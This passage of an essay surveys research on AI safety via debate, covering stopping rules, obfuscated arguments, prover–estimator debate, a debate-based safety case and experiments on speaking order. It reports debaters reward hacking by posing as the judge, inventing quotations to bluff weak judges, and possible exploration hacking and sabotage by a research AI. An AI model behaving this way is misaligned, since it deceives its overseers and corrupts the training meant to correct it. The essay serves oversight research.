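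Gho and colleagues count the stopping rule as an advantage over debate, which they say relies on a subjective verdict or an arbitrary limit on rounds. But the rule's window of three forecasts and tolerance of 0.2 are arbitrary too. They also assumed good faith in both roles, so they didn't test what a trader would do if it had learned to exploit the rule.

### When a defence costs too much

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from forecasts to decisions of any kind. Copies of one AI system take turns giving a person information, and each piece has a price. The exchange ends when the next copy expects to lose by adding anything. The person then uses everything they have heard to estimate how much each piece improved their decision, and each copy earns that amount minus the price.

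The person waits until the end to give rewards because immediate rewards favour half-truths. In one example, the person thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A persuasive claim raises this to 40%, but the claim together with its proper context raises it only to 20%. A system rewarded more for a bigger immediate change will leave out the context. If the person gives rewards at the end, another copy of the system can earn a reward by supplying the missing context.

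If every copy plays optimally, the first gives the most valuable piece of information that can survive all the replies worth making, and the other copies say nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call such a piece *inextensible*. Their proof works backwards from the end of the exchange, so it applies only to exchanges that end. If every piece had a convincing rebuttal worth making, none would be inextensible.

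Even when rebuttals do run out, a wrong answer can survive because no one argues against it. In the paper's own counterexample, a person is choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and currently prefers the one worth 0. An argument with a small penalty for making it would correct them, but a rebuttal with an equally small penalty would change their mind back. A sound answer to that rebuttal exists, but its penalty is 100. No copy of the AI will accept a penalty of 100 to improve a decision by 1, so no copy makes the first argument either.

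The person's belief is then steady, and nobody wants to add anything, but the belief isn't secure because the copies have arguments that would correct it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from a bad decision never exceeds the cost of defending the right one. That bound would help little in this example, since the cost is 100 and the person can lose at most 1.

### The same answer, again and again, then a jump

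Beliefs can stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly, even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions but have different information. They take turns stating how probable they think something is, and each learns from what the other says. If there are only finitely many things each might know, they always end up agreeing. But for any number of steps, there is a case in which they repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree.

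Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis returned to the subject four decades later. *Rational Dialogues* (2023) gives a dialogue that goes 25%, 25%, 25%, 25%, 75%, 75%. A shorter dialogue built in the same way shows how an estimate can stay the same for several turns and then change. Two clerks want to know whether a passport arrived on time. It is equally likely to be any of 80 passports. The first clerk knows which office issued it, and the second knows the month.

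| | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 9 on time, 3 late | None | 24 late |
| South office | None | 3 on time | 9 late |
| East office | 24 late | 8 on time | None |

The passport came from the North office in May.

1. The first clerk says 25%, because 9 of the North office's 36 passports were on time. This tells the second clerk nothing, since the figure is 25% for every office.
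2. The second clerk also says 25%, because 9 of the 36 passports issued in May were on time. For June the figure would have been 100%, and for July 0%, so the first clerk now knows that the month was May.
3. The first clerk says 75%, because 9 of the 12 passports that the North office issued in May were on time.
4. The second clerk realises that the office must have been North and also says 75%.

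The second clerk's "25%" repeated the first clerk's answer but ruled out two of the three months. With more offices and months, the clerks repeat themselves for longer. The rule from Gho and colleagues would have stopped the longer dialogue at the third "25%".

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove more generally that any finite list of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 could be the start of a conversation between two rational people, who could go on to agree on any other probability in that range. A record of someone's beliefs therefore can't show on its own that the beliefs have settled, however long they have stayed the same, just as watching a program run can't show that it will never halt.

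Two people's beliefs may settle for good without reflecting everything they know between them. A review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, posted under the same title on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret and want to know whether the results match. Both roll a six. Each thinks the chance of a match is one in six. They would think the same whatever they had rolled, so they learn nothing by exchanging this figure, however often they do it. If Alice said "I rolled a six", Bob would know the answer immediately.

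The 1982 paper describes such cases as rare, because different information usually leads to at least slightly different probabilities. In the review's second example, the dice are slightly unfair, and a six comes up 17.0% of the time. Someone who rolls a six then puts the chance of a match at 17.0%, which reveals the roll because no other number gives that figure. This works only if people state their probabilities exactly. Three other numbers have chances of 16.6%, 16.7% and 16.8%, so if people rounded to the nearest whole percentage, "17%" would no longer reveal a six.

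## Does the problem return when debaters and judges have limited resources?

The people in these dialogues work out everything that follows from what they hear. The complexity proofs for debate assume similar abilities in debaters and judges, but in practice debaters miss good replies, judges make mistakes and debates stop early. The problem can return even though these limits don't make rebuttal endless, because premise 1 of the argument from endless rebuttal has to hold only where the debate stops. If a convincing reply to the last claim exists, and the judge can't settle that claim alone, one more turn might have changed the verdict.

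A debater may fail to find a rebuttal that exists. Premise 1 is then true of the claim the debater leaves unanswered, which doesn't have to be the last one. Suppose Bob knows that Alice's total for 1,048,576 numbers is wrong because he has seen the true total, but he is too slow to add up either half. If he picks a half at random each time, his chance of following a single error through all 19 challenges is 1 in 524,288. Otherwise, he leaves the false half unanswered at some point, Alice gives true sums from then on, and the judge confirms a true claim at the end.

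Premise 5 applies again when the judge can't check the last claim. This happens if the judge lacks the relevant knowledge and, for example, has to take Bob's word about passport agencies. Limited reading time need not cause it, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge may have to read only a few dozen digits of a debate.

A judge who makes mistakes restores a weaker version of premise 5, because they can settle the last claim but may settle it wrongly. Such a judge can also restore premise 1, because more claims have convincing rebuttals when the judge is convinced by bad ones. Training may encourage debaters to look for these mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that convincing the judge of a true solution appears considerably harder to learn than exploiting the judge's blind spots, and concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters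 will learn to manipulate the judge unless the trainers restrict them.

Both premises can hold again if the debate has too few rounds. It can then end before it reaches anything the judge can check, while one side still has a reply to give.

### A toy model

A simple model shows how the debaters' abilities and the debate's length interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

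Suppose the dishonest side has just made a convincing attack on the true answer, so the honest side must reply. On its turn, the honest side finds a convincing rebuttal with probability *h*, and the dishonest side does so on its turn with probability *d*. The turns are independent, and the first side to fail loses.

The honest side wins in the first exchange if it finds a rebuttal and its opponent doesn't, which has probability *h*(1 − *d*). With probability *hd*, both succeed and they are back where they started. In a debate with no limit, the honest side therefore wins with probability

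*h*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *hd*).

The chance that neither side has failed after *k* exchanges is (*hd*)^*k*. If the debate stops there, the dishonest side has spoken last, so it wins if the judge lets unanswered claims stand. The last column of the table covers the case where the honest side gets one more turn before the debate stops.

| *h* | *d* | Honest side wins, no limit | Undecided after 3 exchanges | Honest side wins if stopped then | Honest side wins with one more turn |
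|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 9% | 74% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% | 74% | 13% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 83% | 83% | 14% | 96% |

When *h* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5, speaking last matters little, because the dishonest side usually runs out of replies first. When both are 0.95, giving the honest side one extra turn raises its chance of winning from 13% to 83%. Someone who tested only debates in which the honest side spoke last would see 83% in both cases and might think them equally safe. More rounds would reduce the advantage of speaking last but wouldn't help the honest side much, since equally able debaters each win about half the time however long they argue.

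In both the first and last rows, the honest side is one-fifth as likely to fail as its opponent, so without a limit it wins about as often in each. But in the last row both sides fail so rarely that three exchanges settle few debates. Bringing the undecided share below 5% takes four exchanges in the first row and 49 in the last. A limit that suits weak debaters may therefore be far too short for strong ones, even if the honest side has the same relative advantage. If *h* and *d* are both 1, as premise 1 assumes, the cut-off decides every debate.

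These formulas multiply probabilities, so they fail if the turns aren't independent. Suppose the dishonest side can always reply on half of all questions and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 0.5, but with *h* at 0.9 the honest side wins only 45% of unlimited debates instead of 82%. After three exchanges, 36% are undecided instead of 9%. The honest side does even worse if the liar can choose the subject, as Demski imagined one doing by steering towards an inexhaustible line of argument. Dependence can also shorten debates, for instance if the debaters use up the obvious replies and each new one is harder to find.

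### Flaws that neither side can find

A flaw that both debaters miss at the start may be just as hard for them to find after 50 turns. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), reported that dishonest debaters can often build an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to find its factors. Alice says that it is prime because it has no factor below a certain size and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Alice can keep dividing the ranges until one is small enough for the judge to check, and the judge will almost certainly find no factor in it, so the false claim stays unanswered although an answer exists. The judge can't simply reject every argument of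 this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example itself to fool a judge, but as far as they could tell, debaters could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

### Giving a probability for each piece

The doubly-efficient protocol avoids hidden flaws by making a debater write out its whole argument, which is impractical when the argument is very long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters keep following a single path, but no longer expect Bob to find the flaw:

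1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each answer is.
2. Alice breaks the claim in dispute into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. At the last level, human judgment settles it.

Alice starts with a larger expected reward if Bob thinks her answer is likely to be right. After that, she gains if she correctly names the direction of his errors and loses if she gets it wrong, in proportion to the size of the errors. At levels before the last, the rules compare Bob's probability for a claim with the probabilities he gives its subclaims.

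Suppose Alice's answer is true only if ten subclaims are all true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the answer is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, she gains 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero, so she can't expect to gain unless she knows something about where the flaw is. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim himself, and would have failed nine times out of ten.

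As in the earlier proofs, people can check the last claim, and Alice no longer wins just because Bob can't find the flaw.

### When small doubts add up

The same method can be unfair to an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob again says that the answer is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the answer, but because he has spread his error over ten subclaims, Alice gains only 0.1 when she challenges one.

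Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Smaller values of ρ are better. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10.

Claims that rest on plenty of overlapping evidence do well by this measure. Suppose Alice says that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The majority would disappear only if a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) were wrong, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of disappearing, even if the mistakes tend to occur together.

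Li and colleagues, whose later protocol lets Bob object to a fragile breakdown, contrast this with a majority of 50 papers out of 99, where ρ is 50 because one bad paper would overturn the majority. If Bob doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of Alice's argument. If Alice says two thirds of the papers support her claim when no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. Over three such levels, his chance of catching the lie is at least one in 64. If ρ were 50 at each level, the guarantee would be only one in 125,000.

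Prover–estimator debate guarantees that an honest Alice earns a positive reward on average, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and her breakdown is stable. It also guarantees that for any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her reward low without needing much more computing power than she has.

How much more work Bob may need than Alice depends on how many subclaims she makes at a time. The bound on his work includes a factor of eight for each subclaim in a round, which multiplies to 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, which the trainers don't have. They know that a suitable Bob exists, but they have to find him through ordinary training.

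If Alice has only unstable arguments, she can lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this limits the protocol's usefulness but not its safety, because the estimator can still beat a false argument. Mathematical proofs are clearly affected, since one wrong step can invalidate them, and they suggest having a computer check those parts of an argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers later corrected the error. The guarantee for Bob is an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. Li and colleagues prove their guarantee for each question separately.

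### A test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to act as the prover and the estimator. The models were versions of Meta's Llama with about one, three and eight billion parameters, and they debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger AI models stood in for the human judge and decided each final subclaim by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates, so that its probabilities would match those verdicts, and the prover after every fifth batch.

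Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The smallest prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The larger models showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could read the passage. The subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. When that happens, the judge learns little about the original answer from correctly checking the last subclaim.

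Guan and Hou don't think this refutes prover–estimator debate. They argue that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that training will find the intended behaviour, and their results support this. The experiment can't establish their further claim that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. Their largest model had only eight billion parameters and trained for just 120 rounds, and they list model size and computing power among the likely causes. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for.

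### What a safety case would have to assume

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for the UK AI Security Institute. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results. Developers would have to defend four claims:

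1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low while people are using it.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in that setting.

The claim about training assumes that the debaters don't hold back. Buhl and colleagues worry about *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The claim it could have countered would then go unanswered, even though the debater had the ability and a turn to answer it. Buhl and colleagues list some ways to detect exploration hacking, but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

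The argument that a skilled debater rarely gives wrong answers relies on comparing debate with an imaginary process that would take far too much computation to run. This process would follow every argument and counterargument to a maximum depth and ask simulated human judges about each endpoint. Debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with much less work. For this to work, the protocol must withstand hidden flaws, and it needs stability to be useful. The imaginary process must also give the right answers, which is doubtful if convincing rebuttals continue beyond the maximum depth. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a debater could defend a false claim by using the same word in different senses in different subclaims. In prover–estimator debate, the human judges only the last subclaim and might never notice.

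The sketch also assumes good human judgment. Random mistakes should cancel out over many training debates, but systematic ones won't. The same distinction matters for the final research paper, which people would use only if it passed several debates. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three independent debates. But if one false paper in ten exploits a bias that the judges share, repeating the debate will not catch it.

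Finally, the system must work in a setting where a few mistakes do little damage. Buhl and colleagues propose keeping the research system in an offline data centre and resetting it regularly. They say nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. A year later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* still listed convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments among the assumptions such an argument needs.

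### How much attack does a claim survive?

A debater with limited resources cannot show that a claim is unanswerable by trying replies one at a time. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest a more modest standard called *bounded defensibility*, the amount of computational "firepower" that a group of arguments can withstand before it is defeated. The limits on an attack include the time available, the number of attempts and the attackers' reasoning ability.

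Bob's claim that expedited service takes only two weeks does badly by this standard, since anyone who adds the mailing time can rebut it. A claim that had survived a thousand rebuttal attempts by a much stronger debater would do better. A truncated debate could then show, for example, that a claim survived six objections from a particular system. This would not prove the claim, since a stronger system might still rebut it.

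Bricman and colleagues note that an exhaustive search that finds no counterexample can prove a claim, whereas failing to disprove it with limited effort provides only limited evidence. How much a judge can learn from a limited search depends on how likely the search was to find a rebuttal if one existed. Suppose there is an even chance that a convincing rebuttal exists, and that attempts to find it are independent.

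| Chance that one attempt finds an existing rebuttal | After 100 failures, chance that one exists | After 500 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |

Failed attempts to refute a claim are therefore weak evidence for it unless the judge knows how hard a flaw would be to find. In the RSA example, the false claim about factors could survive any feasible attack, and so could a correct proof that the test for primes works. But Barnes and Christiano suggest that the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof. Persuading the judge of this may be harder in their physics debates, where an expert may distrust an argument only because it feels wrong after years of solving similar problems.

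## What do experiments show about the last word and extra rounds?

Giving one debater an extra reply makes the debate longer and usually gives that debater the last word. If the verdicts then improve, either change could be responsible. Experiments therefore have to test separately whether the judge favours the last speaker regardless of merit and whether extra rounds make the judge more accurate.

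### Answer, critique and reply

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind compared debates of one, two and three statements in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. One model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. They used three formats:

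- In format A, the judge reads only Alice's solution.
- In format AB, Bob adds a critique.
- In format ABA, Alice then replies to the critique.

In every format, the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob, if he takes part, earns 0.25.

*Reward hacking* means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. To detect it, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with an answer key, which they didn't use to train the debaters. They measured the agreement with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

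MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

The table uses invented numbers to show what reward hacking looks like. Alice gives 100 solutions each time, of which 70 are right.

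| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Late in training | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |

Alice earns more without solving any more problems. The judge's accuracy is 71%, only one percentage point higher than if it accepted everything. The MCC is a clearer measure of how uninformative the late verdicts are.

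Something like this happened under format A, where Alice's reward rose while the MCC and her own accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of her solutions contained text in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. Under AB, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% under A. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. The researchers put the probability that AB has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

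Alice's reply made no difference in preliminary tests with this judge, whose verdicts were already holding up under AB. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. With the weakened judge, the MCC held up best under ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Alice learned almost as well from the weakened judge with the reply as from the standard judge without it. The researchers show these results in graphs and don't state the size of the differences.

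### Should Alice have the last word?

Under AB with the weakened judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge readily believed him. Alice could have answered these claims by pointing to what she had written, but she had no turn left.

ABA gives her that turn. She learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob in her replies, but the judge still seemed to focus more on the mathematics than it had under AB.

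This doesn't establish that the solver should speak last. Alice also has the last word under A, which did worst. Going from AB to ABA both adds a statement and changes the last speaker, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Testing a fourth format, ABAB, would help. If its verdicts were as good as ABA's, the added statement would be the more likely explanation for ABA's results. If they were worse, the explanation would probably be that Alice had the last word.

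The best order may also depend on how often Alice is right. If Bob speaks last, he may end on a false criticism of a correct solution, and if Alice speaks last, she may end on a false defence of a wrong one. With the standard judge, Alice was eventually right about three-quarters of the time. If she was right nearly as often with the weakened judge, there were more correct solutions to protect from false criticism than wrong ones to expose. If a solver were usually wrong, it might be better for Bob to speak last.

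Training can still work even when false last claims lead the judge to wrong verdicts. In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him. Yet Alice learned to ignore her instructions, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as with ordinary instructions. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was still her easiest way to win.

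Bob's behaviour under the standard judge supports Demski's concern that a zero-sum debater will keep arguing when it should concede. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he almost never did, because he earned reward only when the judge voted against Alice.

### One critique or three

Extra rounds also made almost no difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether the solution was correct. Both then spoke for two rounds. The researchers compared these debates with shorter ones in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening.

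The tests covered five pairs of debater and judge. In three pairs, the judge's verdicts were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from the solver alone, and the short and full debates led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. In the other two pairs, neither version improved accuracy.

The judges that benefited from debate tended to check the critic's objection themselves. They worked through the problem in 91–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which didn't benefit, worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts after seeing only the solver's side, but in 31% after a full debate. It treated the critic's disagreement as something to summarise rather than check. A judge that can check the first objection has little need for further argument about it, which fits the DeepMind result for the standard judge.

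DeepMind's weakened judge seemed to benefit from Alice's reply, whereas the judges that did less checking did not benefit from extra rounds. But these judges' critics were no better than the judges themselves at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the critics had little to contribute in any number of rounds. The study also used debaters that it hadn't trained to debate, and by its own account it can't show whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

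In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, extra rounds helped the judges when people debated, but hardly at all when GPT-4 did.

### Before and after three rounds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about unfamiliar technologies. Each side made three statements of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false answer before and after the debate. The study involved 507 people across five experiments and several AI judges.

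| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The large models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate could not improve their accuracy much.

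People who heard a single advocate didn't improve, going from 51% to 49%. This makes the gain from debate more impressive, but the people who judged debates started below the 50% expected from chance, so some of them may have given up a mistaken belief and then guessed.

The researchers report accuracy before the first round and after the third, so their comparison can't show whether one round would have been enough or whether a fourth would have helped.

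Debate could also reinforce a judge's mistake. In a separate test, the researchers instructed AI judges to start with a false general belief about the technology. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%.

Discussion among the judges had mixed results. Groups of people were right 63% of the time before discussing a debate and 62% afterwards. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, but rose from 58% to 64% for panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

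AI judges can also reach agreement quickly without becoming more accurate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied a panel of AI judges who debated among themselves. With six judges, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 55% to 95% after one round and eventually to 99%, while accuracy barely changed. Almost all the judges who switched sides joined the majority. Asking judges to reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer accounted for about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so most of the new agreement didn't require an argument. A rule that ended the discussion once everyone agreed would usually have stopped it after one round, often when all the judges were wrong.

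### Does the last speaker win?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found signs that an AI judge favours the second speaker. Four language models debated each other on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debater made three statements. Each of the six pairings had 290 debates in which the debaters took turns, and in five pairings the second debater won significantly more than half of them.

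The second debater has two advantages in this format. It can reply to all three of its opponent's statements, while the first debater can reply to only two. It also makes the last statement, which nobody answers. The experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributes.

The second debater may also have had the easier side. Before each of these debates, one model read a description of a judge who disagreed with it, then chose a side. It often chose the side that the described judge would like, leaving the other side to its opponent. But the actual judge had no such personality and, as another language model, may have shared the debater's original opinion. The actual judge also tended to favour the same side of a question regardless of which model argued for it, with 86% agreement across repeated debates. If the model that chose a side also spoke first, it would often have picked the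 losing side.

In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides, so comparing the two formats doesn't remove this problem. The questions also had no agreed answers, so Carro and colleagues couldn't test whether speaking order made the judge less accurate.

People seemed to favour the *first* speaker in a more recent experiment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The sides took turns and made three statements each. Participants picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The study was mainly about rhetorical tricks, such as unnecessary jargon, and the gap was wider in the debates without any, at 75% and 32%.

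These figures come from only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story, so for judging the effect of order the sample is closer to four observations than to 369. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so stories with stronger evidence against the first speaker's suspect would have produced the same result. Among the participants who explained their choice, the first speaker won 72%, 66%, 71% and 49% of the verdicts in the four stories.

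While preparing the experiment, Liu and colleagues also had six language models judge the debates. On the four debates without rhetorical tricks, the models chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, whereas people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. People and models may respond differently to speaking order, but four debates are far too few to be sure.

Speaking first was also an advantage in *When Order Matters* (2026), which studied groups of three models that discuss a question and decide by majority vote. A strong model had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke before two weaker models than when it spoke after them, and the group's answers were more accurate. But the speakers were also the voters, so an early speaker could persuade the others before they had taken a position. A judge who decides only at the end might react differently.

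### What the remedies leave unanswered

Experimenters often avoid the second speaker's advantage by having both debaters speak at once, so that neither can adapt a statement to what the other says in the same round. But the debate then ends on two unanswered claims instead of one. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both used simultaneous turns in 2024, according to Carro et al. The later study of human and AI judges did the same because of the bias that Carro et al. had found.

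Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge has to read one statement first, so experimenters present each debate in both orders and average the verdicts. Suppose an unbiased judge would choose the true answer 60% of the time, while a judge biased by order chooses it 80% of the time when the statement defending it comes second and 40% when that statement comes first. The biased judge's average is also 60%, so the bias cancels out.

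Suppose the judge always believes whatever it reads last. The true and false answers then each win every time in one order and never in the other, so both average 50%. The averaged verdict doesn't show which answer is true, and the last claim in each order is still unanswered.

Swapping the order is harder when debaters take turns, because the second debater's statements reply to the first's and would make no sense if they came first. Experimenters have to hold a new debate with the other side starting, and the debaters may make different arguments.

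An extra reply lets a debater answer what would have been the last claim, but the reply itself then goes unanswered. Adding it is worthwhile if it is less likely to mislead the judge than the claim it answers. This seems to have been true when Bob tried to bluff the weakened judge. The standard judge was harder to bluff, and the reply added nothing with that judge.

Experimenters can also limit how much the last speaker says. In DeepMind's early tests without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but they also left Bob less room to explain a real but subtle error.

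The detective debates instead barred new evidence from the closing rebuttals. This rule stops a debater from saving its best fact until nobody can reply, though the last speaker can still misinterpret a fact that both sides have discussed. Liu and colleagues applied the rule to every debate, so their results can't show how much it helped.
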